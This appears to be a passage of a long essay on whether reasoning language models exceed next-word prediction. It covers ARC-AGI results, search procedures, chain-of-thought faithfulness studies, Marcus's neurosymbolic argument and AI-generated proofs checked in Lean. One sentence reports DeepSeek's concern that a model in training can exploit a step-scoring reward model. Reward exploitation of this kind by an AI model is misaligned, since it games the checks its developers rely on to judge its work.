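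GPT-4o scored 5%, so the jump to o3 was large. The textbook adds that scaling up base models roughly 50,000-fold, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5, raised their scores only from 0% to about 10%. This is good evidence that o3 added something besides size. It is weaker evidence that o3 can adapt to anything new, because simple enumeration, in which a computer tries a great many candidate programs, had reached as much as 50% years earlier without a language model, according to ARC Prize.

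The token counts allow a check on Chollet's mechanism. The cheaper setting used 335,000 tokens over 6 samples, and the expensive setting used 57 million over 1,024. Both come to about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra computation went into more attempts of the same length. On a second set of 400 public puzzles, the samples in the expensive setting were only about half as long as in the cheaper one. A system that used a larger budget to search deeper would be more likely to produce longer samples. This system seems to have generated many separate solutions and then chosen among them in some way. A more elaborate search inside each sample is still possible, but 56,000 tokens is also a plausible length for one long chain of thought.

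OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, about 300 of 400. Using them was legitimate because they exist to teach the format and the basic concepts, and 300 is far fewer than the millions Chollet had in mind when he warned about memorisation. But OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had no version of the model without this training to compare it with.

The released o3 scored lower, with 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). It scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few to score. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model, tuned for chat and without the computation that the December system had used. So Chollet's strongest claim rests on a system the public never got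 to use. Even so, 53% was ten times GPT-4o's score, and ARC Prize estimated that typical systems that write a single chain of thought reach at most about 30%. It suggested that o3 might use more advanced sampling, and again called this speculative.

Chollet has since narrowed his objection. In January 2025, in a remark that Willison reposted, he said that passing ARC-AGI-1 "says rather little about how intelligent your system is". Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* that reasoning systems had shown non-zero fluid intelligence, the ability to handle problems one has not prepared for, but only in domains their training covers well. They expect a task to be reliably automatable when the pretraining text contains enough knowledge of it and a program can check the result. Much of mathematics meets both conditions, and they cite the gold medals at the 2025 International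 Mathematical Olympiad as an example. For mathematics, the objection is now much weaker than the claim that an LLM can only fetch.

Chollet and colleagues also found signs that ARC puzzles had entered the training data of newer models. Their test presents grids as plain numbers and never mentions colours. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, matching the colour code used in ARC puzzles. They could not say how much this helped.

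### Three procedures that people call search

A reasoning model solving the Countdown puzzle of making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 might write that 9 × 5 = 45, 45 − 7 = 38 and 38 − 4 = 34, note that this misses, and then find that 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) = 24. The model backtracks within a single text, which one network writes token by token. The failed attempt stays in the text and can influence what follows.

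Alternatively, the model writes six separate solutions, and a vote, a checking program or a second network picks one. The o3 figures seem to fit this procedure best.

In tree search, a program outside the network keeps several unfinished solutions at once. One may have reached 28 with 5 and 9 left to use, and another may have reached 45 with 4 and 7 left. An evaluator scores each solution, and the program extends the promising ones and drops the rest. Chollet compared this procedure with AlphaZero.

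Everything depends on the evaluator. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. A complete solution is then right $0.2^5$ of the time, or once in 3,125 attempts, which means writing about 15,600 steps for each success. With an evaluator that always recognises a right step, the model needs about five tries per step, or 25 steps in all. If the evaluator also accepts one wrong step in five, an accepted step is right with probability

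$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times0.2}\approx 56\%,$$

and the whole solution is right about 5% of the time. That is still more than 150 times better than sampling complete solutions blindly, so it is easy to see why people expected reasoning models to work this way.

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 describes two approaches that the company tried and abandoned. One was a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labels were too expensive to collect in bulk. A model in training can also exploit such a scorer, so DeepSeek did not use one in R1-Zero's rewards.

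The other attempt was a tree search modelled on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. DeepSeek divided answers into parts, used a value network to guide the search, then trained both the language model and the value network on the results. Text has far more possible continuations at each point than a board game has moves, and when DeepSeek limited the branching, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. A good enough value network was also hard to train. DeepSeek added that a search guided by an already trained value network can improve answers, and that its failures don't show that the methods are useless.

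Board games are easier for this kind of training. According to the summary of *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode on building AlphaGo from scratch, AlphaGo's search suggests a strictly better move at every turn, so the network can learn from each move. But in RLVR, a single reward may have to cover more than 100,000 tokens.

In the transcript on Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang also finds it mysterious how a network with only ten layers can "amortize" the results of a very deep search, so that after training it plays well without looking ahead. A developer could therefore use tree search to train a reasoning model and release one that does no tree search. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI used tree search to train its models or whether the released models use it. Kambhampati was guessing too, since the notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Subbarao Kambhampati* (2025) list among the episode's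 topics how o1 probably uses reinforcement learning similar to AlphaGo's.

R1 shows that a strong reasoning model doesn't need a search in which an evaluator chooses between branches. When it answers, one decoder writes one text, and any searching it does is backtracking within that text. R1 still counts as language prediction in two of the four senses, because it generates token by token and works without other programs. Chollet's claim that o3 goes beyond the LLM paradigm may be true of o3-preview, but it doesn't apply to reasoning models as a class unless backtracking counts as leaving the paradigm.

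Search outside the model can still add a lot. Chollet and colleagues verified a program by the company Poetiq that repeatedly asks Gemini 3 Pro for a solution, checks it and asks for a better one. On ARC-AGI-2, the model scored 31% by itself, at $0.81 per puzzle, and 54% inside the program, at $31 per puzzle. A critic can reasonably say that the additional 23 points don't belong to the language model alone. The 31% was more than ten times what o3 had scored that spring, though some of that gain may come from ARC data in training.

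### What writing out steps adds to a fixed network

Long reasoning can help even when it involves no search. LeCun complained that a model does a fixed amount of work per token. This also limits how many operations can build on one another before the model outputs a token, because information passes only once through a fixed number of layers. When the model writes a token and reads it back, the result of the last layer becomes an input to the first, and the chain of operations can continue.

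One calculation starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by 101, and repeats. Starting from 2, the sequence runs 2, 4, 16, 54, 88, 68. Because 101 is prime, a mathematician can skip ahead. If the divisor is instead the product of two large unknown primes, nobody knows a shortcut, and some cryptographic schemes depend on there being none. A network with 60 layers that could do one squaring per layer could do at most 60 before it had to answer, so it couldn't compute the thousandth. If it wrote down each result, it would need to do only one squaring at a time and could reach the thousandth with the same weights.

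William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a general version of this in 2023. Roughly, a transformer that may write $t$ tokens before it answers can carry out any computation that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, completes in $t$ steps. The extra power is limited, because a Turing machine can reproduce what the transformer does in a number of steps that grows roughly as $t^2 + n^2$, where $n$ is the question's length. Without intermediate tokens, the same kind of transformer can compute only what certain shallow circuits can, and most theorists believe these circuits cannot solve many problems that a Turing machine solves quickly.

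The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. It also assumes an idealised network, for instance one whose numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. But it applies to any transformer that generates text token by token, including GPT-3. The added power comes from generating text this way, which supports antirez's view that long reasoning doesn't turn an LLM into something else. A critic who infers the limits of next-word prediction from what a network can do in a single pass therefore describes only models that answer immediately.

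### Kambhampati's "no extra magic"

Before o1, Subbarao Kambhampati, an automated planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his group argued that LLMs can't plan on their own but can suggest plans for an outside checker to test. When o1 did much better on the group's planning problems, they gave it a separate label, large reasoning model (LRM). Kambhampati and colleagues still use that label in 2026, and contrast LRMs with earlier LLMs that learned only from "our digital footprints".

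Yet Kambhampati now also says, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), that LRMs are LLMs with more specific training and that "there is no extra magic". The two statements are consistent if the label describes how developers trained the model and the remark describes the kind of network. In that case, "LLMs can't plan" is a claim about models trained only on existing text. If he meant the network, o1's results count against the claim.

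Kambhampati's explanation of how these models succeed is close to Chollet's explanation of why earlier ones failed. He thinks an LRM does "approximate retrieval" from its training data, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. In his account, the chain of thought is like muttering to jog one's memory. It changes the text that the model conditions on, which makes a useful continuation more probable, and the words need not describe any reasoning. Chollet believed that o3 had gone beyond fetching stored programs, whereas Kambhampati thinks LRMs do an improved kind of fetching. He does not deny the results, and told Quanta Magazine "We are in wondrous times" when asked about an OpenAI model's solution to a famous open problem in geometry in May 2026.

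One of his arguments is weaker than it first appears. He finds it implausible that an LLM would describe its reasoning step by step before giving a solution, because he thinks this is much harder than guessing the solution. Guessing may well be easier when the answer appears in the training text. But for the thousandth squaring, writing out the steps is easier, because each step is small and the model's layers can't compute the answer directly. New mathematics probably involves both kinds of work, since a model may recall a lemma in one token and then need a page of calculation to apply it.

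### What the intermediate text does

Much of the evidence for Kambhampati's view comes from mazes. His group trained transformers on examples that each contained a maze, a record of the squares A\* considered, and the path it found. A\* is a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, and its rules are exact, so a program can check every line the trained model writes. The group found only a loose relation between a valid record and a correct path, especially on mazes unlike those in training.

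Kambhampati and colleagues then trained other models on records that belonged to different mazes. Models trained only on these swapped records solved new mazes about as well as those trained on correct ones, and accuracy fell only when the training mixed the two. The researchers suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than the meaning of the text. Further training with GRPO raised accuracy without necessarily making the records more valid, even in models that had learned from swapped ones.

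A swapped record contains nothing about how to get through the maze at hand, so the network must have found the path some other way, within its layers or while writing the path. The written search was therefore unnecessary for those mazes. The experiment gives little reason to expect the same on a problem that needs more successive steps than the network can do in one pass, because the intermediate results then have to be somewhere in the text. The GRPO finding also conflicts with Wen and colleagues' results on competition mathematics, where the model trained by reinforcement learning wrote valid chains more often than its base model. Wen and colleagues used another language model as the judge, while Kambhampati used an exact program, but competition mathematics is much closer to the tasks in dispute than mazes are.

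Kambhampati's group got a similar result with pretrained Llama and Qwen models on question answering. Fine-tuning on wrong intermediate steps followed by right answers worked better than fine-tuning on correct steps. In both cases, though, the developers supplied the training text, whereas a model trained by RLVR generates its own.

The length of a chain of thought is also a poor measure of how much thinking a problem needs. A transformer trained on complicated mazes failed on grids with no walls, often writing until it reached its length limit. In a milder case reported by Chollet and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro solved an ARC puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

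Quanta Magazine reports a 2025 study of models closer to those that do serious mathematics, by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. In leading open reasoning models, between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal causal effect on the answers to benchmark mathematics questions, and removing half of them barely lowered the score. The other 40% to 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect. Steps with minimal effect are what one would expect from backtracking, though not from a proof in which each line supports the next. A mathematician can throw away pages of failed attempts without harming the proof, even though those pages may have been needed to find it.

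In 2024, researchers at New York University, including Merrill, showed that a model can do well with strings of dots in place of a readable chain of thought. The dots give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel. But they carry no results forward, because the next token is a dot whatever the network computes, so they can't lengthen the chain of dependent operations. Dots might help a model compare many pairs of numbers at once, but they wouldn't let it square a number a thousand times in sequence. The result fits Merrill's remark to Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees a chain of thought is meaningful. It is also compatible with his theorem, which concerns what a model could do with meaningful intermediate results.

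In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed a 2025 report by Apple researchers that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed completely on puzzles past a certain difficulty. He said the results were wrong, caused by a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 on don't have the problem. Apple did not make its researchers available for interviews. Bubeck's reply doesn't address the maze experiments or the study of steps with little effect, which concern what the text does rather than how often the answer is right. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted his broader point that failures of small open models may not carry over to the newest products.

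Bubeck also said of the geometry proof that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that anyone can read the chain of thought because OpenAI released it. But OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. Readers can use the summary to check that the argument is sound, but not to tell whether the original text was a search, a calculation or a prompt that happened to work. To find that out, researchers would need to delete or swap parts of the original and see whether the answer changes. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models private, so outsiders have run these tests only on open models.

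## Which mathematical results came from a model alone

Outsiders can often find out which other programs and people contributed to a mathematical result, even without the model's raw reasoning. This is most relevant to a claim by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. For about thirty years he has argued that neural networks need to work alongside symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to explicit symbols, as a calculator, a database or Lean does.

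### Marcus's claim

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus said he thought a thinking system needs three things. The first is operations on variables. The rule $y=3x+2$, for example, gives the right answer for any $x$, even one no one has seen before. The second is structured representation, so that "horse rides astronaut" differs systematically from "astronaut rides horse". The third is a way to keep records of individuals separate from knowledge about kinds, and he warned that systems without one would hallucinate.

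In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Gary Marcus proposed combining deep learning, "which excels at perceptual classification", with symbolic systems, "which excel at inference and ...". His 2022 article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* argued that more pretraining data and computation alone would not fix reasoning errors, and again recommended hybrids, which he calls neurosymbolic systems.

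Marcus made two separate forecasts in these texts. He said that scaling up pretraining would not be enough, and as far as anyone knows, every system that now does research mathematics has had further training. He also said that symbolic programs would be part of the solution, and that forecast is harder to judge.

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) claimed that the second forecast had come true. Since 2023 OpenAI has let some models write Python code and run it in an interpreter, and o3 does this too. Marcus cited a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 that showed scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard benchmark. The scores levelled off as computation grew when the model had no tools, and were much higher when it had them. He also noted that the models in Apple's puzzle study could not write code, and that another group got much better results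 on the same kind of puzzle by letting models such as o3 use code.

One of Apple's puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of rings between pegs. Eight rings need at least $2^8-1=255$ moves. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time lists all 255 correctly only about 28% of the time ($0.995^{255}$), while a program of a few lines lists every move correctly. This is good evidence that a network carries out long procedures unreliably and that an interpreter fixes the problem. It is weaker evidence about proofs, because a mathematician looking for a proof usually has no known procedure to follow.

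A defender of language models can object that o3 with an interpreter is much weaker than the hybrid Marcus proposed in 2018. In his proposal, the network handles perception and the symbolic system handles inference. In o3, the network decides when a problem calls for a program, writes the program and interprets the output, while Python only executes it. The network itself has not gained explicit variables or a database of individuals.

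Marcus largely grants this. He quotes Chollet's view that an LLM combined with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic, but he also writes that AI needs "far more integration than a mere bolt-on would provide" and that leaving LLMs at the core may be a mistake. So he uses a wide definition of neurosymbolic AI to claim victory and a narrow one to describe what is still missing. He suspects that GPT-4 was not a pure LLM because its guardrails included symbolic filters, and he counts running several attempts and combining the results as borrowing from symbolic AI. Under a definition that wide, almost any commercial product would support his forecast. Under the narrow definition, none of the systems below is the hybrid he wanted, and their success counts against his view that such a hybrid was necessary for mathematics.

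Marcus also wrote in 2025 that "code agents", programs in which a language model writes and runs code over many steps, inevitably fail on complex tasks that require reasoning. That was too strong, at least for proofs, because Anthropic has since had its models formalise Fermat's Last Theorem by writing a 13-million-line proof in Lean. The outside mathematician whom the company asked to examine the code could compile it, though he needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Marcus could reply that the models had the kind of help he had long recommended, since Lean reports every error exactly.

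### Where a symbolic program can act

How much credit a symbolic program deserves depends on when it acted. During training, a checker can mark the model's answers, as DeepSeek's did for R1. During reasoning, the model can run Python code or check a draft proof in Lean, then continue from the results. In a steered search, a program outside the network selects which unfinished solutions the model works on next. After the model has finished, someone can check the proof in Lean.

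A solver is a stand-alone language model if it receives no program's output between the question and the end of its answer. R1 meets this condition, and so does a model whose finished proof someone later translates into Lean, because the later check doesn't change the proof. A model that runs code while it reasons or works under a search program does not.

Training with a checker still supports part of Marcus's argument. He notes that DeepSeek acknowledged using symbolic rules to generate training data, and he suspects that other companies do the same. A network trained on a checker's feedback owes some of its ability to a symbolic program, even if it later runs without one. But this doesn't show that a network needs a symbolic program while it solves a problem.

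If Lean rejects a proof and someone sends the error message back to the model for another try, Lean is contributing to the reasoning as well as checking the result. Publishing only the proofs that Lean accepts can also make a model look more reliable than it is. If a model's proofs are right one time in ten and its developer publishes only those, a reader can't tell it from a model that is always right. To judge what a model can do alone, readers need the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.

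### From AlphaProof to the olympiad gold medals

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, used Lean at nearly every stage. After people translated the problems into Lean, a language model proposed proof steps, a search program modelled on AlphaZero chose which unfinished proofs to extend, and Lean rejected invalid steps. Lean's checks also supplied the reward in training, which continued during the contest on variations of the problem AlphaProof was trying to solve. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. Some problems took AlphaProof up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Marcus counts AlphaProof as a successful neurosymbolic system, and he is right, because it could not have solved the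 problems without Lean.

A year later Google entered a version of its Gemini model that worked in ordinary language from start to finish. This system and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits, earning 35 points, a gold-medal score. Olympiad coordinators graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its own. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison said that OpenAI's model thinks for hours, whereas o1 thought for seconds.

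These results came in the same month as Marcus's essay, and they are awkward for him because the new systems beat AlphaProof's score without a symbolic half. If Bubeck's description of OpenAI's model as using no tools is accurate, the model is a stand-alone solver in the sense above. OpenAI did not say how many attempts the model made per problem or how the submitted one was chosen, so some doubt remains about how it worked. If a second network chose the submission, the model did not work alone, although that network would not be a symbolic program.

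### Research results without Lean, or with Lean afterwards

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Erdős conjectured that among $n$ points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can't grow much faster than $n$. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports the company's statement that an AI system solved the problem autonomously. In the same article, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said he had once tried to disprove the conjecture and failed.

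OpenAI gave the unit-distance argument to several mathematicians before publishing it. They checked it without relying on a formal certificate and judged it favourably. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm what the model did before it answered, because the published reasoning is an edited summary. If the model had no access to code or a proof checker, the result is the clearest case of research mathematics by a language model working alone.

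OpenAI followed it with ten more results and described the order of work more fully. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the company's account in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, using tokens that would cost about $2,000 in total at the price of an existing OpenAI model. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model's help, and the formalisation came last. On this account, Lean checked finished proofs and did not help find them. People did more than in the olympiad, but their part was in writing up the results.

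Anthropic described a similar order of events for a result about the Riemann zeta function. Someone had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It could not, but it found a different result while trying. It offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then examined the work while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

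### What a Lean certificate covers

Confidence in the larger results of autumn 2026 rests almost entirely on Lean, so it matters what Lean certifies. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, lists four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code before calling a theorem correct. Does the statement in the code match the theorem in the paper? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid?

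His example of a failure on the first question is a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n\geq 3$, $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so $0^3+0^3=0^3$ is a counterexample. The statement still compiles, because compiling a statement only shows that it is well formed. No proof of this false statement could compile, but if a misstatement happened to be true and easy to prove, its proof would be a valid certificate for the wrong theorem.

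Some theorems take a lot of code just to state. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. The formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

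### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for the motion of a three-dimensional fluid can break down, for instance by giving an infinite speed, when the fluid starts out moving smoothly. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had produced a proof that the equations can break down, with both a paper and a Lean formalisation. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows.

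TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures of 10,000 agents and 88 hours, which is about a century of one agent's work if all of them ran the whole time. Even if every agent was a copy of the same network, another program had to start them and pass results between them, so the model did not work alone. But a program that passes messages is very different from the symbolic reasoning that Marcus had in mind.

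A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported on 6 October that the Lean proof does not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code still solves the problem. OpenAI said its models might have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has verified one of them, and the other, which people can read, still needs checking by hand. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing and led the project that formalised his proof, lists the forced breakdown among the theorems that people or machines have formalised in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). This supports Hansen's view that the theorem is safe.

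### The October manuscripts

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October 2026, released 722 manuscripts about 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems attempted. An average result took computation equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly put at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total was between $0.4 million and $4 million. The Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* repeats a report that the Navier–Stokes effort alone cost millions.

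OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, names one exception, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and quotes a line of the prompt telling the model that it is meant to resolve the problem even if the problem is "open". According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Even a single agent can usually call tools, and 20 million tokens is probably more text than the model can take in at once, so some outside program may have divided or condensed the work.

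Leech and colleagues say that 42% of the results come with a complete Lean certificate. According to Xena, however, about 38 of the 290 papers with Lean code have code that does not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. That leaves about 250 papers, or 35% of the release, whose code at least states the main result. Buzzard had no reason to expect the other tests to fail, but nobody had yet run them systematically.

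OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics.

The missing certificates suggest that the model did not build every proof with Lean. If it had, a finished Lean proof would exist for every paper, and a sign error could not have survived. For more than half of the papers, it seems likely that the model wrote an ordinary proof first and that OpenAI planned to formalise it later. Buzzard's impression was that OpenAI published with some of the formalisations incomplete. The model may still have run other code while it reasoned, and a checker may have played a large part in its training.

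On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more solutions. It published the model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how fast algorithms can be. For the third, OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, the subject of another Millennium problem, exists mathematically. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists, which says it wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, decides what to do. No forecast should be scored as right or wrong based on this proof until it is published.

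### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, have real part one half. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, posted a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines that he said proved the hypothesis. He did not publish his machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical prose because it ran to more than 250,000 pages.

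The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) followed a day later. It avoids the difficulty with Axiom's theorem because it uses the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which people had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is Mathlib's own version, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. This matters because Lean itself has had a bug that let it accept one. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result.

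Sutherland's separate checks found that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The library also proves the generalised hypothesis, but only for the Dirichlet L-functions, one family of related functions. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. The institute considers a prize only after a proof has been published, two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The theorem is therefore about as secure as machine checking can make it, but mathematicians have barely begun to understand the proof.

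The proof did not come from a model alone. Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which settles a similar statement in a simpler setting using a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. He says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*). He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and that he isn't yet expert in the parts it worked out. His timeline runs from October to 16 November (International Business Times, *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?*, 2026).

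Lean must also have been part of the work. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) dates the discovery to late on 15 November, five days before the release. If Claude wrote the whole library after that, it wrote more than three million lines a day. If it began earlier, Lean was checking parts of the argument while others were still missing. Either way, nobody produces that much working code without running it and correcting the errors. The proof therefore supports Marcus in the wide sense, because a symbolic program caught mistakes that neither Alpöge nor Claude could have found by reading. It also goes against his 2018 division of labour, because a person and a neural network made the inferences and the symbolic program only checked them.

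The table sets out each result as it stood on 22 November 2026.

| Result | Solver and outside programs | Attempts or computation | Human part | Not disclosed | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 olympiad | Language model under a search program, with Lean throughout | Minutes to three days per problem | Translated the problems into Lean | Little, since Google later published the method | Lean, then human graders |
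| Olympiad gold medals, July 2025 | OpenAI and Google models writing ordinary proofs; OpenAI's had no tools, by its own account | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Google supplied general hints and sample solutions | Number of attempts per problem | Olympiad coordinators (Google); three former medallists (OpenAI) |
| Unit distance, May 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model, autonomous by the company's account | Not in the announcement's summary | Edited the published reasoning | Raw reasoning | Outside mathematicians |
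| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | OpenAI agents; Lean for the formal version | 10,000 agents, 88 hours | Set the task | Model and training | Lean proof stands, but does not match the paper |
| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | One agent per result, by OpenAI's account; Lean for some | About 4,000 problems, 372 with results | Chose the problems and wrote the prompts | Model, training, most prompts | Three withdrawn, 14 repaired; Lean states the main theorem for about 250 |
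| Yang–Mills, October 2026 | OpenAI model | Unknown | Committee controls release | The proof itself | None in public |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Claude, with Lean | Months of joint work | Alpöge chose the approach and supplied key ideas | Version of Claude | Four formal tests passed; experts are still working to understand it |

### How much secrecy prevents

The day after the October release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI's description would never pass peer review. He asked whether the model had produced each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or had gone back and forth with Lean. He said outsiders knew nothing about the architecture, training or failure rate. He wrote that the system could be a step toward AGI or "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain" that would not work anywhere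 else.

He was at least partly wrong about the failure rate, because OpenAI did say how many problems it had tried. It didn't say how often the model produced a convincing but false proof, or how many of those proofs were discarded before publication. As noted above, most of the papers don't look like the product of a dialogue with a proof checker, which partly answers his question about Lean. His questions about architecture and training remain open. An advisory group set up by OpenAI urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and computation behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

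Marcus is right that nobody can infer from these papers how well the system would do outside mathematics. But even if a company published every detail of its training, readers still wouldn't know whether the ability carries over to medicine or law. The only way to find out is to test the model on those subjects, so outsiders need access to the model more than they need a description of it. Sutherland asked for such access when he said that people should be able to replicate the results.

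OpenAI's secrecy makes only some forecasts impossible to score. A critic who forecast that no AI system built on a language model would prove an important open theorem has been wrong since the unit-distance result, unless the part OpenAI hasn't disclosed is something other than a language model. A forecast that a language model would need a symbolic program to do it can't be scored on the October papers, because OpenAI hasn't said which tools the agent could use. The olympiad results count against this forecast if the developers' statements about tools are accurate.

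Secrecy also lets both sides claim the same result. If OpenAI revealed that its agents had used Lean, Marcus could call them neurosymbolic, and if they had not, he could still point to the checker in their training. Bubeck could call them next-word predictors in either case. For each result, OpenAI could remove much of the ambiguity without revealing trade secrets by stating whether the solver could run code or query Lean before it answered, and how many attempts it made.

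## How to score a prediction when the systems have changed

Even if OpenAI published every tool call behind its proofs, people would still disagree about whether the critics were right, because scoring a forecast also requires knowing what the forecaster meant. Some of the words in this dispute changed meaning when the systems changed.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring experts' forecasts, and Dan Gardner discuss a similar problem in *Superforecasting* (2015). In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said there was no chance that the iPhone would get any significant market share. His forecast looks ridiculous if the market is US smartphones, but much less so if it is all mobile phones sold worldwide. Nobody can score it without first deciding what "market" and "significant" meant.

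Tetlock recommends a clairvoyance test for forecasting questions. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "LLMs will never really reason" fails this test, but "No system trained only to predict text will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2030" comes close to passing.

Numbers and deadlines make a prediction easier to score, but they aren't always enough. Patel gave Chollet both when he asked whether the largest model would reach 80% on the ARC puzzles within a year. But he didn't say how much computation a model could use, and o3-preview passed 80% only in its high-compute setting. He also asked about the largest model, and o3's gain probably came from something other than size.

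Chollet's answer, "pretty skeptical", gave no probability. The usual penalty for a probability forecast is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If o3 counts as a success, the penalty is 0.81 for a forecast of 10%, 0.49 for 30%, and 1 for a flat denial. Chollet did not rule the event out, so giving him the full penalty would be unfair.

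### Five steps

1. Quote the claim and date it. If the author restates it later, score the new version as a separate forecast.
2. Decide whether the author said that something was impossible, that it was not sufficient, or that something else was necessary.
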